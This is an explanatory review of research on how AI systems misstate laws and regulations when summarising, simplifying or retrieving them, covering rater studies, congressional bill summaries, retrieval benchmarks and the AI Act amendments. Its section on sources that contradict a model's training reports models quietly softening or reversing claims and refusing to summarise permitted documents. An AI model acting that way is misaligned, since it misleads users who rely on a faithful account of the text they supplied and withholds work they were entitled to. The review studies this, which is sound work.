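DetailBench works well for rules that divide neatly into parts. Many legal sentences don't, so someone has to judge their rewrites as a whole. The FrJUDGE study by Beauchemin and colleagues shows how difficult that is.

One study used 312 hard-to-read passages from Quebec's standard home and car insurance forms, each one to five sentences long. GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version) rewrote them in French from a short prompt that asked for simple sentences with the same meaning. Fifteen of the rewrites served as practice, and five law students scored the other 297, taking up to five minutes for each. Neither the model nor the students had the rest of the contract.

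Some rewrites changed very little. In the definition of a deductible, "the amount you must pay" became "the amount you pay" and "stipulated" became "indicated", which seems harmless. Where another clause removed an exclusion from the home coverage "under the following conditions", the model wrote "under certain conditions". Little is lost if the list of conditions still follows the rewritten clause. But if the rewrite appears by itself in a guide, a policyholder learns that the exclusion sometimes doesn't apply, without learning when.

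The students first rated each rewrite as accurate (7 to 10), imprecise (2 to 6) or off-track (1). They then looked for hallucinations, omissions, inconsistent terms and confusions, and subtracted one point from the top score in that band for each. A 10 meant only that the legal meaning "tends to be preserved", because most of the students were reluctant to call two sentences equivalent.

The band a student chooses affects the score more than the errors the student finds. Two students could find the same single omission, and one could give the rewrite a 9 for being basically accurate while the other gives it a 5 for being imprecise. This may help explain why the students agreed so little. Their scores matched only 26 percent of the time, though that is a strict measure on a ten-point scale, where a 9 and a 10 don't match. Two students were stricter than the rest, and Beauchemin and colleagues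 suggest this may be because raters filled in context and case law that the model didn't have.

FrJUDGE can't provide an error rate for GPT-4 Turbo because the five raters' scores disagree so much that their average depends heavily on who the raters were. Beauchemin and colleagues used these averages to train and test automatic metrics, so the metrics have the same problem.

People seem to agree more when the question is narrower. The same students agreed more about what type of clause they were reading (0.55 on a scale up to 1) than about its legal meaning (0.10). The experts who recorded details for DetailBench reached 0.76 on a similar measure. The comparison is rough because technical standards are probably easier to agree on than insurance contracts, but it suggests asking a reviewer "Is the six-month minimum still there?" instead of "Is this accurate?"

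### AI summaries of bills in the US Congress

The largest expert review of AI summaries of legislation so far comes from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the research arm of the US Congress. CRS writes the official summaries of bills and has a large backlog. FedScoop reported that members had introduced more than 14,000 bills in the current Congress by May 2026, and that 12 people were responsible for summarising them.

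The Congressional Research Service (CRS) spent two years testing six AI models on about 1,000 bills. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that less than 3 percent of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). The political news platform Legis1 put the number of summaries at 3,000, so fewer than 90 would have passed.

CRS judged the summaries on coherence, relevance and objectivity as well as accuracy, so this number isn't an error rate. A summary could be faithful to the bill and still fail on another standard. The tests began around 2024, so some of the models were probably much weaker than those available now.

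CRS's standard is also extremely high. In written testimony to a House subcommittee, Wilson (2026) recounts that the Acting Librarian of Congress, whose institution includes CRS, said it could not tolerate a single hallucination. Even a careful model would often fail that standard. If a bill summary has fifty details and the model has an independent 6 percent chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of a perfect summary is 0.94⁵⁰, or less than 5 percent. A pass rate near 3 percent is therefore compatible with models that get most details right.

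Other reviewers have been more positive, probably because they were asking for something different. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) reports that a panel of experts, including members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, found that AI often provided helpful summaries and comparisons of legislation, but that the models could not always explain what they did not know. A summary can help someone decide which bills to read and still be unfit to publish as an official account of a bill. A compliance explainer needs to be closer to the CRS standard, because its reader will act on the details.

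CRS now wants to give AI a smaller role. According to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, Donfried said her staff had divided the work of writing a summary into steps. She thought AI could be very helpful with an early step, identifying bills about to reach the floor so that analysts can start with those. An error there would put a bill in the wrong place in the queue but wouldn't misstate the law. CRS also plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in fiscal year 2027, which should give more up-to-date results.

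Some congressional offices already use AI. FedScoop reported that an amendment summary sent to the House Rules Committee still contained the words "Claude responded." The member who had submitted it said that most staff use AI.

### When the source contradicts what the model learned

The errors so far look like accidents, but models also change a source more systematically when its content conflicts with what they learned in training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 940 pairs of short documents. The documents in each pair had the same wording and layout, except that one made a claim that the models accept and the other made the opposite claim. Both presented the claim as the conclusion of a large study. The models only had to summarise the document, so a faithful summary would report the claim even if it was false, though it could add a separate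 disclaimer.

Every model was less faithful to the documents that contradicted it, by between 4 and 32 percentage points. The newest model in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, had the largest gap. It faithfully reported 99 percent of the claims that agreed with it but only 67 percent of those that contradicted it. Larger models in the same family tended to have larger gaps, such as 26 points for the large version of Llama 3.1 compared with 7 for the small one. Newer and larger models are usually better at copying details, but this result suggests that they may not be better at reporting text that contradicts them.

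Some models softened the claim, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims". On safety-related topics such as health misinformation, Claude often refused to write the summary, which is at least easy to notice. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, stated the opposite of the document's claim in 47 percent of its summaries on those topics, without indicating the change.

Asking the models to reason before writing often made their summaries less faithful. Claude's share of faithful summaries of the opposing documents fell to 10 percent, frequently because it treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment.

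None of these documents were laws, and most of the effect came from topics that models learn to handle carefully during safety training. Ordinary compliance rules rarely cover those topics. The gap was much smaller for plain facts and mathematics, and close to zero for subjective questions where the models had no firm view.

This may matter most for explainers of amended laws. A model trained before July 2026 was probably trained on many copies of the old Article 4 of the AI Act, which imposed a duty to "ensure" AI literacy. If a user pastes in the new text, the model might still write "ensure". It might also repeat the original date of 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems, which appears on many web pages. Either error would be unfaithful to the text in the prompt, and the user might not suspect it because they supplied the current law.

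Telling the model to be faithful only partly solves the problem. When Zahraei and colleagues added an instruction to report the source without adding knowledge, opinion or judgment, faithfulness typically improved by about 9 points, but five of the fifteen models tested became less faithful. One of them, Gemma 3 12B, had been adding honest disclaimers to otherwise accurate summaries of sensitive claims. The instruction banned these disclaimers as well as corrections, and the model's faithfulness on those topics fell by 26 points.

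The gap seems to come largely from how developers train models after they have learned to predict text. In the large version of Tulu 3, the gap grew from 4 points before DPO to 31 points after. Liu and colleagues used DPO to make models more accurate, so the important factor is probably which answers the training rewards. When Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the training pairs for one model so that faithful summaries of disputed claims counted as the better answers, the gap fell from 22 points to 11.

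## Errors made when adapting an explanation to its readers

A lawyer reading about a rule usually wants its conditions and its source. A compliance officer wants an instruction for a written procedure, and a small-business owner or member of the public may just want a yes or a no. A writer adapting an explanation for each of them will cut different parts of the rule, replace different terms and choose a firmer or softer tone, and any of these changes can misstate what the rule requires.

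### One rule for three readers

*Automated Agencies* (2023), by the law professors Blank and Osofsky, gives an example from US immigration law. Permanent residents (green-card holders) who want to become citizens must generally have lived in the country continuously for at least five years. Under a federal regulation, 8 C.F.R. § 316.5(c)(1)(i), a trip abroad of more than six months but less than a year "shall disrupt" that continuity unless the applicant can convince the immigration service otherwise. This applies even if the applicant is still a permanent resident.

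Suppose a company wants to send an employee with a green card abroad for eight months. The versions in the table are fictional.

| Reader | Version | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The company's immigration lawyer | "An absence of six months to a year breaks continuous residence for naturalisation unless the applicant establishes otherwise to the agency's satisfaction." | The point that keeping a green card doesn't help, which this reader already knows |
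| The compliance officer | "Do not post green-card holders abroad for six months or more." | The employee's chance to prove otherwise, and the link to citizenship |
| The employee | "A long trip abroad could affect your citizenship application." | Both time limits, and the fact that she has to prove her case |

The version for the compliance officer has the firmest tone and is the least faithful. It turns a rule about citizenship applicants into a ban on employers, so the employee could lose a posting she was free to accept. The version for the employee is true, but it doesn't tell her whether eight months counts as long.

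The immigration service's real explanations have similar problems. Its web page on the subject uses "may disrupt" where the regulation uses "shall disrupt". Its chatbot, Emma, had handled more than 35 million inquiries by 2020. When Blank and Osofsky asked it whether permanent residents could leave for eight months, it replied that trips of less than a year usually don't affect permanent resident status. This is correct but leaves out the effect on citizenship. To find the warning, a user would have to follow a link about "physical presence" and read the page that opened beneath the chat.

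Blank and Osofsky describe Emma's answer as too narrow. The software had sorted the question under permanent residence, whereas a lawyer might have considered the employee's wider plans. A reviewer who compared the answer with the rules on permanent residence would find nothing wrong with it.

### Simplexity

In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2017) gave that name to official explanations that present the law as clear and simple without showing that it is still complex. A guide that leaves out an exception is an example of simplexity if the exception is still law, but it is simple and accurate if Congress has repealed the exception.

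Osofsky (2016), in *Smart Takes*, lists three distortions that she and Blank found when they reviewed the free guides that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, publishes for taxpayers. The guides present contested law as settled, add the agency's own interpretation to the law, and leave out exceptions and other parts of the rules.

A plain-language gloss can lead readers to put something in the wrong legal category. In one example, a pizza shop owner pays $6,000 to repair plumbing after a flood, twice the usual annual cost. Under the Treasury regulations, the owner generally can't deduct the cost of an "improvement" straight away. In its guide, the IRS says that improvements "are generally major expenditures" and gives new plumbing as an example, so the owner may well decide not to claim the deduction. But the regulations contain no "major expenditure" test, and some of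 their examples suggest that the cost may be deductible.

Blank and Osofsky found the same distortions in the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, an online tool that gives users an answer after a fixed series of questions. In one test, a car salesman wanted to know whether he could deduct the cost of a business degree. The tool's answer was yes, although the IRS has often challenged such deductions and courts have ruled both ways.

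*Exceptional Cases*, Cauble's (2025) essay on their later book, describes a version of this example with a different problem. The tool ended its answer with a note that employees can no longer deduct education expenses at all. The user was an employee, so the note reversed the answer above it.

An omitted exception can also cost the taxpayer money. In another example, a student's parents use the tool to find out whether her swimming scholarship is taxable. The university requires her to stay eligible for competitions and perhaps help with fundraising, so her parents enter the whole scholarship as payment for services, and the tool's answer is that the money is taxable. Under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship isn't taxable if the university would not cancel it when the student can't take part. The tool's questions didn't cover cancellation.

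These examples don't show how often the tools are wrong, because Blank and Osofsky picked them out. At an event for the book in November 2025, Osofsky said the systems get answers wrong "a fair number of times", as Graedon reported in her law school's magazine, but she gave no measured rate.

Professional readers see the same guidance. When Cauble asked 143 paid tax preparers which sources they would check for a client, 59 percent mentioned informal IRS guidance or the IRS website unprompted, but only 4 percent said they typically use IRS publications alone. Tax software often follows the wording of the publications too, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight*, an article about their role in the tax system.

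This research mostly predates generative AI. In *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025), a chapter of their book, Blank and Osofsky describe their study of federal tools from 2019 to 2023. Officials told them that no tool composed its own answers and that agency staff vetted every response. The distortions therefore came from human decisions, and every user who chose the same options got the same answer. A language model can simplify a rule in the same ways without anyone approving the wording, and it may give the next user a different version. Cauble notes that agencies had avoided generative AI for this kind of guidance because it might depart from the law, though some governments have tried it, including New York City with its MyCity chatbot.

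### Why agencies simplify

Agencies have to explain laws that they didn't write. Blank and Osofsky (2025) point out in their chapter *Simplexity* that Congress often passes legislation full of errors and ambiguities. The Plain Writing Act of 2010 still requires federal agencies to write clearly for the public.

Officials also believe that people won't read a longer answer. In ten interviews that Blank and Osofsky held in late 2021, one official said that "people don't read and they don't want a lot of content". Another described usability tests in which people asked questions that the answer they had received already covered. The agencies responded by shortening their answers.

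The way agencies measure success adds to the pressure. Osofsky said that they rely mainly on satisfaction surveys and on how often a tool replies "I don't know", which rewards definite answers. Some officials also considered their tools effective because the answers matched the agency's own summaries of the law, but that test can't catch errors already in the summaries.

### The case for simplifying

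A text that readers can't understand also leads to breaches. *Simplicity Lost* (Blank and Osofsky, 2022) cites a 2007 IRS report that attributes a significant amount of unpaid tax to complex law, which causes "errors of ignorance, confusion, and carelessness". The opening sentence of the regulation on improvements, for example, has four cross-references, and a pizza-shop owner given an exact copy would probably have to guess what to do.

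Simple answers work well for simple questions. The Interactive Tax Assistant was reliable on topics like filing deadlines, and Osofsky considers automated tools a great way to answer basic questions that would be hard to work out from the tax code.

More detail doesn't always help either. Cauble tested this with the question of whether a man with breathing problems who leaves his smoke-filled city on his doctor's advice can deduct the cost of the trip as a medical expense. One group of 176 people read the IRS publication, which excludes trips for a general improvement in health even when a doctor recommends them. Another 174 used the online tool, which shows that exclusion only to people who have already answered that the trip is primarily for medical care.

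Of those who read the publication, 77 percent concluded that the taxpayer couldn't deduct the trip, compared with 53 percent of those who used the tool. The law on this point is uncertain, so neither figure is an error rate. But the format changed what people believed in all four of Cauble's scenarios. In a scenario about cosmetic false teeth, the tool left out a detail that mattered. In another, about a prize, the extra detail was irrelevant and could mislead readers.

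Osofsky suggests that the IRS flag its own simplifications, so that readers know where the full rule is more complicated. An AI-written explainer could do the same. It can often also keep the exception in plain words. For the employee with the green card, it could write: "If you are abroad for between six months and a year, you break the five years of residence you need for citizenship, unless you can prove otherwise. This can happen even if you keep your green card." These two sentences use no legal terms and keep everything that her version in the table lost.

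### When the answer depends on what the reader mentions

Chatbots can adapt an answer to the facts a user provides, but people without legal training may not know which facts matter. Some of the questions a tool asks are also harder than they look. In the business-degree example, the Interactive Tax Assistant asked whether the expenses related to a trade or business "already established" at the time. Cauble notes that these words sound ordinary but carry a lot of legal meaning.

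A pilot study in *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots for Chinese civil cases, measured how much laypeople leave out when they describe a case. Eight law students and eight other undergraduates read about real cases for two minutes each, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. The law students included 87 percent of the details that experts considered important. The other students included 68 percent, although their messages were almost as long. The sample was small, and people may remember their own disputes better than a stranger's. Still, if a user leaves out an important fact, a chatbot could restate a provision accurately for the facts it received and give that user the wrong answer.

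### Measuring readability and accuracy together

Some legal studies measure both how easy an explanation is to read and how accurate it is. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared answers from 15 models with answers by legal experts. The experts' answers scored as easier to read, averaging 45 on a Spanish readability formula compared with 40 for the models. Models that wrote longer answers tended to score higher on correctness, with a correlation of 0.78.

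Models that write longer answers tend to be more accurate, so a café owner who asks for two sentences might get a less accurate answer. But the better models may just write more, and the correlation doesn't show what happens when one model shortens its answer. Readability formulas also correlate imperfectly with actual understanding, especially for technical material, according to *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026).

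A single score that combines accuracy and clarity can hide legal errors. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), law students rated simplified Vietnamese legal texts from 1 to 5. Their score for legal accuracy was a weighted average, with 40 percent for preserving the core rule, 30 percent for completeness and 20 percent for clarity. A two-point gain in clarity could therefore offset a one-point loss for changing the rule. Scoring clarity separately would avoid this.

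Another approach is to check the rewrite against its source and then test whether people understand it. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) describes a Gemini-based system that aims to simplify text without adding or losing information. Other Gemini models checked whether the drafts were complete and supported by the original, and the researchers then gave readers multiple-choice questions. The legal part of the study had 806 participants but only five documents. Because the checkers came from the same model family as the writer, they may also have missed some of its errors.

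### Studies that change the reader

Very little research on legal explanations compares audiences directly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) notes that legal experts write most reference summaries, with little attention to particular users. Nobody appears to have asked models to explain the same regulations to lawyers, compliance staff and the public, and then checked each version against the law.

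The nearest legal study is about roles in court cases. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each write four summaries of each of 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions, for a total of 1,600. For each decision, a model wrote one summary without a role, one as a judge and two as the opposing sides, such as prosecutor and defence attorney.

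The summaries for defence attorneys and private-law attorneys included fewer of the court's facts than the neutral ones, even though o1's were much longer (its defence summaries averaged 670 words, against 337 for those without a role). Three annotators with Swiss legal training reviewed ten of the cases and judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20 percent of its prosecutor summaries.

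The automatic counts show a much weaker slant. The defence versions included favourable facts at a rate only 1 to 4 percentage points higher than unfavourable ones, and the gap was slightly larger, at about 5 points, in the summaries without a role. The annotators may have reacted more to the order and framing of the material than to which facts it included. The prompts also told the models playing attorneys to summarise arguments for their client and rebut the other side, so the researchers had asked for some slant.

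The effect may be smaller for explainers of regulations, because most regulations, unlike court decisions, don't have winners and losers. It could still matter when a compliance officer types "you are our company's lawyer" before asking about a duty. Cho and colleagues warn that models might also infer a user's role from earlier conversations and adapt without any instruction, but they didn't test this.

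The most direct comparison of audiences comes from medicine. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on summarising 200 clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and payers such as insurers. The prompts told the models to use only the trial record. No audience consistently got more faithful summaries, although the patient versions scored slightly worse for unsupported claims. These claims were the most serious problem overall, averaging 1.55 on a scale from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful).

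Only 51 of the 1,800 summaries had human scores, all from one person. If they were evenly spread, each audience had about 17, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between audiences. Every summary also had to be 150 to 200 words long. A member of the public would often get a shorter explanation than a professional, but the study didn't test whether this extra cutting makes an explanation less faithful.

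## Errors made when finding the provisions that apply

When the logistics company asks a chatbot how long to keep its recruitment tool's logs, it probably won't paste in Article 26(6), so the software has to find that provision. If the search returns the wrong passage or misses one that matters, even an answer faithful to the retrieved text can misinform the company.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval software usually splits the law into passages, ranks them by relevance to the question, and puts the top few in the prompt.

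The simplest way to split a law is to cut it at a fixed length. Yang, Bian and Tang (2026), who built an assistant with the drug company Roche, warn in *RegGuard* that this often breaks a clause apart or merges unrelated text. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, split US state codes more carefully, into passages of up to 1,000 tokens that never ran across two sections. The passages overlapped by 200 tokens so that fewer sentences would be lost at a cut.

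To rank the passages, an embedding model turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The passages whose lists are closest to the question's come first. Many systems combine this with BM25, an older formula that favours passages sharing rare words with the question. Some then add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the top passages after reading each one together with the question. Yang and colleagues use one because embedding models process the question and the passage separately and can miss distinctions of scope, conditions and exceptions.

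In the last step, Hariri and Ho passed the model the top five results and the whole section around each one. Passing on more results makes it less likely that a relevant provision is missing, but also adds irrelevant text that the model may use by mistake.

### When the rest of the rule is elsewhere

Search tools rank passages higher when they resemble the question, but the provisions that limit a rule often don't resemble it. For example, the AI Act defines a deployer in Article 3 and sets the dates from which it applies in Article 113. Neither article mentions logs, so a search for the rules on logs could miss both. The examples in the table come from the AI Act and the July 2026 act that amended it, but the restatements and mistakes are fictional.

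| Passage found | Accurate restatement | What the search missed | Resulting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(ba), a new ban | "You may not use an AI system that generates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent." | Article 5(1a): the ban on use covers only deployers who use the system for that purpose | A design studio gives up a general image generator because someone could misuse it |
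| Article 11(1) | "Small and medium-sized enterprises may simplify their technical documentation." | The definition of such an enterprise, which is in a 2003 Commission recommendation outside the Act | A company has to guess whether it qualifies |
| Article 10(5) of the 2024 text | "Providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process sensitive data to correct bias." | The amending act deleted this paragraph and created Article 4a, which also covers deployers | A deployer concludes that the Act gives it no such permission |

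A search can return part of a sentence in a law without its main clause. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an item in the US Code that is only a noun phrase about "efficiencies or cost savings" from moving agencies into "the Corporation". The main clause is several lines higher and requires the President to send Congress a reorganization plan covering a list of points. A general-purpose search returned the item and two neighbouring provisions, but not the main clause or the definition of the Corporation. A model working from those passages could easily and wrongly describe the item as a duty to save money.

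### How often a search finds the right passage

*RIRAG* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ObliQA, the best-known dataset for measuring these errors in financial regulation. It is built from 40 regulatory documents, 640,000 words in total, from Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own regulator. GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions from single passages and from groups of passages on the same topic. An entailment model then removed questions that didn't fit their passages, leaving 27,869. Experts from the regulator reviewed 991 of these and considered every one realistic. They judged 87 percent of the linked passages relevant, and another 9 percent relevant but not a direct answer.

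The usual measure is *recall at ten*, the share of a question's relevant passages that appear among the ten highest-ranked results:

Recall at ten = relevant passages in the top ten / all relevant passages

If the search ranks only one of two relevant passages in its top ten, the recall for that question is 0.5. The reported figure is the average over all questions.

*AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos, 2024) describes an Athens team's entry in a competition based on ObliQA. On the public test set, BM25 alone had a recall at ten (the share of relevant passages ranked in the top ten) of 70 percent. Embedding models specialised in law and in finance reached 77 and 79 percent, and a weighted combination of all three reached 81 percent. The final system, which added a reranker, reached only 69 percent on the organisers' hidden set of 446 questions and came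 fourth.

The team chose the combination's weights on the public set, which biases the 81 percent figure upward. That can't explain much of the drop, because the finance model reached 79 percent without any such weights. The hidden questions were probably harder, or different in some other way.

Recall may be even lower in everyday compliance work. GPT-4 Turbo wrote each question from the passage that answers it, so the question and passage are likely to share vocabulary, whereas a café owner would use her own words. About three-quarters of the questions are also linked to only one passage. The answer key contains only the passages used to write each question, so missing a definition or exception elsewhere doesn't lower a search's score.

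### Following cross-references

Ju and Lee (2026), in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, tested questions whose answers depend on several provisions. Their test set, RegOps-Bench, covers 12 Korean documents, mostly on publicly funded research, from statutes to a practitioner's manual. A full answer may need a duty from the statute, its conditions from a decree and a spending limit from a notice. They used Gemini 3 Flash to expand 56 official frequently asked questions to 231.

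They also used a stricter measure, *full coverage*, the share of questions for which the top ten includes every governing article. This suits compliance better than recall, since an answer based on three of four articles may omit an exception in the fourth.

Their search method, RefWalk, follows the citations in the law:

1. Software maps the citations in advance. For example, "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree" becomes a link from the statute to the decree.
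2. A language model reduces the user's question to a topic and its conditions, such as who is acting, when, and how much money is involved.
3. An embedding search finds a first set of articles, and RefWalk adds the articles one citation away from them, with a lower score.
4. A reranker compares each article with three versions of the question: the original wording, the topic and conditions alone, and both together. Each article keeps its best rank from the three, so an article that matches only one version well can still come out near the top.

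The table compares the full coverage of RefWalk and a plain embedding search.

| Type of question | Number | Embedding search | RefWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One article, no conditions | 48 | 85% | 90% |
| Two or more articles, or a condition | 81 | 48% | 59% |
| Several documents, or many articles | 45 | 13% | 20% |
| A condition combined with several documents, a sanction or similar complexity | 57 | 5% | 11% |

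RefWalk did better at every level, but on the hardest questions it found all the governing articles for only 6 of 57. It follows just one citation from each starting article, so it can still miss articles that are linked through a longer chain of citations. On questions about HIPAA, the US health-privacy rules, every method had a recall at ten of at least 90 percent, which Ju and Lee attribute to those rules' flatter structure. A compliance tool that works well on one regulation may therefore do badly on another.

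These results come from a search that used small embedding and reranking models, and larger ones might find more articles. Fixed rules determined which articles counted as necessary, so some "missing" articles might not matter to a lawyer. For instance, questions about exceptions automatically required the article on prior approval.

Better retrieval also solves only part of the problem. When Ju and Lee gave Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from 2026, exactly the right articles, the score for its claims rose only from 38 to 44 out of 100. The scores came from an LLM judge that may have been strict. Requiring the model to list each claim under the article it came from raised the share of its citations that were correct from 57 to 68 percent, although it left out slightly more of the articles it should have cited.

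### Surveying a whole legal code

A statutory survey lists every provision of a certain kind, or answers one question for many jurisdictions. An employer with staff in twenty US states might need a survey of their unemployment insurance laws. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months compiling a comparison of these laws, and Hariri and Ho turned the comparison into a test called LaborBench.

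On its yes-or-no questions, models from 2024 averaged 54 percent correct without retrieval and 66 percent with it. The best combination of search and model, which used Google's Gemini for both, reached 72 percent.

The model sometimes failed to cite the right section even when the search had found it. In a random sample of 30 answers, the right section was among the top five search results 93 percent of the time, but the model cited it only 73 percent of the time. In almost a fifth of all cases, the model judged none of the five passages relevant. It then answered "yes" for only 12 percent of the rules that did exist, partly because the prompt suggested answering "no" if nothing seemed relevant. A compliance explainer that worked this way would tell readers they had no duty when it had only failed to find the rule.

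STARA, the system that Surani and colleagues built at Stanford, splits a code along the law's own numbering and attaches to each passage its headings, the definitions of its terms, the opening words of any list it belongs to, and later text that modifies it. A broad keyword filter removes clearly irrelevant passages, and a language model (Llama 3.3 70B) reads all the rest one at a time, rather than only the top five or ten.

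Surani and colleagues checked STARA against three lists that people had compiled of federal crimes, reports that agencies must send to Congress, and San Francisco city commissions. STARA found between 99.5 and 100 percent of the entries, and 94 to 98 percent of the results sampled were correct. It also found 514 criminal provisions that the most thorough earlier count had missed.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) ran STARA on 1,647 questions from LaborBench, a harder test, and 83 percent of its answers matched the Department of Labor's. They then checked the disagreements by hand and found that 135 of the 181 rules reported by STARA but missing from the department's comparison were real. After this correction, STARA's accuracy was 92 percent. The true figure may be a little lower, because the team did not recheck answers on which STARA and the department agreed,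 and both could be wrong. Some of the researchers had helped build STARA.

STARA also missed 69 rules. More than a third of these came from two questions where state laws are worded so differently that the keyword filter removed relevant passages. It missed others because states such as Utah and Oregon put the rule in a regulation or policy document, and STARA searched only statutes.

Forty-four errors were mistakes of reasoning. In one, STARA treated a Michigan provision on sharing food-stamp information as authority to deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment payments. Many of the others involved expired rules. When asked how Michigan calculates weekly benefits, STARA gave a formula that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. The answer included that date but still presented the formula as current. Afane and colleagues also blame the question, because it didn't specify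 whether expired rules counted.

### The AI Omnibus and the law in force

The text of the Michigan rule at least included its cut-off date, but an old copy of a law does not show changes made by later acts.

The EU's AI Omnibus shows how this can affect an explainer. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the AI Act. Until the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, an explainer could rely on the 2024 text. The table shows what changed.

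| Rules | Application date in the 2024 text | Current application date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Two new bans, on AI for non-consensual intimate images and for child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

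EUR-Lex lists the Official Journal version of the amending act as in force, and the act's recitals confirm the August 2028 date for products. *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a notice from the European leasing federation Leaseurope, gives both new dates for the high-risk rules. The law firm Cobalt notes that the transparency duties were due on their original date, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives the date for the bans.

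Even the Leaseurope notice mistakenly gives 2 August 2026 as the old date for all high-risk systems, although the old date for those in products was a year later.

Suppose the logistics company asks in December 2026 whether it has to keep its recruitment tool's logs yet. The duty will not apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, but an explainer based on the 2024 text would give this answer: "Yes. Since 2 August 2026, you have had to keep the logs under your control for at least six months." A reviewer who checked it against the 2024 Act would find nothing wrong with the date or the duty. The company would then be storing applicants' data to meet a requirement that doesn't bind it yet.

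An explainer that said the AI Act has been delayed until December 2027 would also be wrong. A business that believed it might ignore the transparency duties, which already apply, or the two new bans.

Adding the amending act to the search collection is not enough to prevent these errors. The act consists largely of editing instructions, such as "paragraph 5 is deleted", with the article named a few lines above. If the software splits the text between the two, the passage is useless because it no longer shows which article is being amended. The old Article 10(5) is a complete and readable rule, so it would probably rank higher for a question about bias and sensitive data.

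Software that tracks changed files may not help either. Roche's assistant checks its document store for new, updated and deleted files, but an amending act arrives as a new file and leaves the old one untouched. Someone has to replace the 2024 text with a consolidated version that includes the amendments, or mark each old passage with the date it stopped applying.

A search can also return secondary sources that misstate the law. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) wrote in the abstract of *LAAF*, a review of who is accountable for AI systems, that the Act's high-risk obligations "have applied since 2 August 2026". The review dates from August 2026, after the amending act had postponed those obligations. A search that included such papers could easily rank this sentence first for the question "When do the high-risk rules apply?", because it answers directly, while the official answer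 is spread over the Act and its amendment.

### When the retrieved rule makes no difference

A model may also give the same answer whatever rule the search finds. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, gave five open models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, together with the rule that governed each case. The models changed their verdicts in only 5 percent of cases when the researchers deleted the rule, 8 percent when they replaced it with one from another area, and 7 percent when they reversed it by changing "must" to "must not".

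Many of the cases were probably easy to decide from the facts alone. The four general-purpose models judged 90 to 92 percent of cases correctly with the rule, and removing it changed their accuracy by at most 4 points. In the cases where removing the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, the models did respond closely to changes in the rule. The largest model was Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, and newer models may use the supplied rule more.

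The risk is greatest after an amendment, because the model may have learned the old law in training. A developer can test for this by giving the model the old and new versions of Article 4 in turn and asking whether a company must *ensure* its staff's AI literacy. If the answer is the same both times, the model isn't using the text it received.

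## Tests of AI assistants on compliance questions

The studies so far mostly test one step at a time, such as copying a threshold or finding an article. Someone who asks an assistant about a legal duty sees only the final answer, and an error at any step can make it wrong. Several tests therefore ask whole systems legal questions and grade the answers. The one closest to everyday compliance work is a 2026 challenge on the EU AI Act, in which the best systems fully answered about 90% of the questions and the weakest about 60%.

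### How the EU AI Act challenge worked

The German regulatory consultancy regenold organised and paid for the 2026 EU AI Act Q&A Challenge. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) describe its 110 open-ended questions in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* One of the three wrote the answer key and another reviewed it. For each question, the key lists up to five points that a correct answer must contain. For example, the question of how the Act defines "risk" has one point, that risk combines the probability and severity of harm, and the question of when a general-purpose AI model counts as posing "systemic risk" has four.

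An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, marked every point as a pass or a fail, and repeated the marking three times (a human reviewer later agreed with all 50 of the judgments he or she sampled). The marks give two scores:

Loose score = points passed / all points on all checklists

Strict score = questions with every point passed / all questions

An answer that contains three of the four points on systemic risk adds three passes to the loose score but none to the strict score. The strict score is more useful to a reader who will act on the answer.

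regenold invited about 50 companies, university labs and individuals, and five entered assistants built for regulatory questions. They saw three sample questions beforehand but none from the test. The organisers added three general-purpose systems as baselines. One was GPT-5.5 with web search, and another was GPT-5.5 with a simple retrieval system that gave it five passages from the Act. The third was an unnamed model with built-in search from early 2025.

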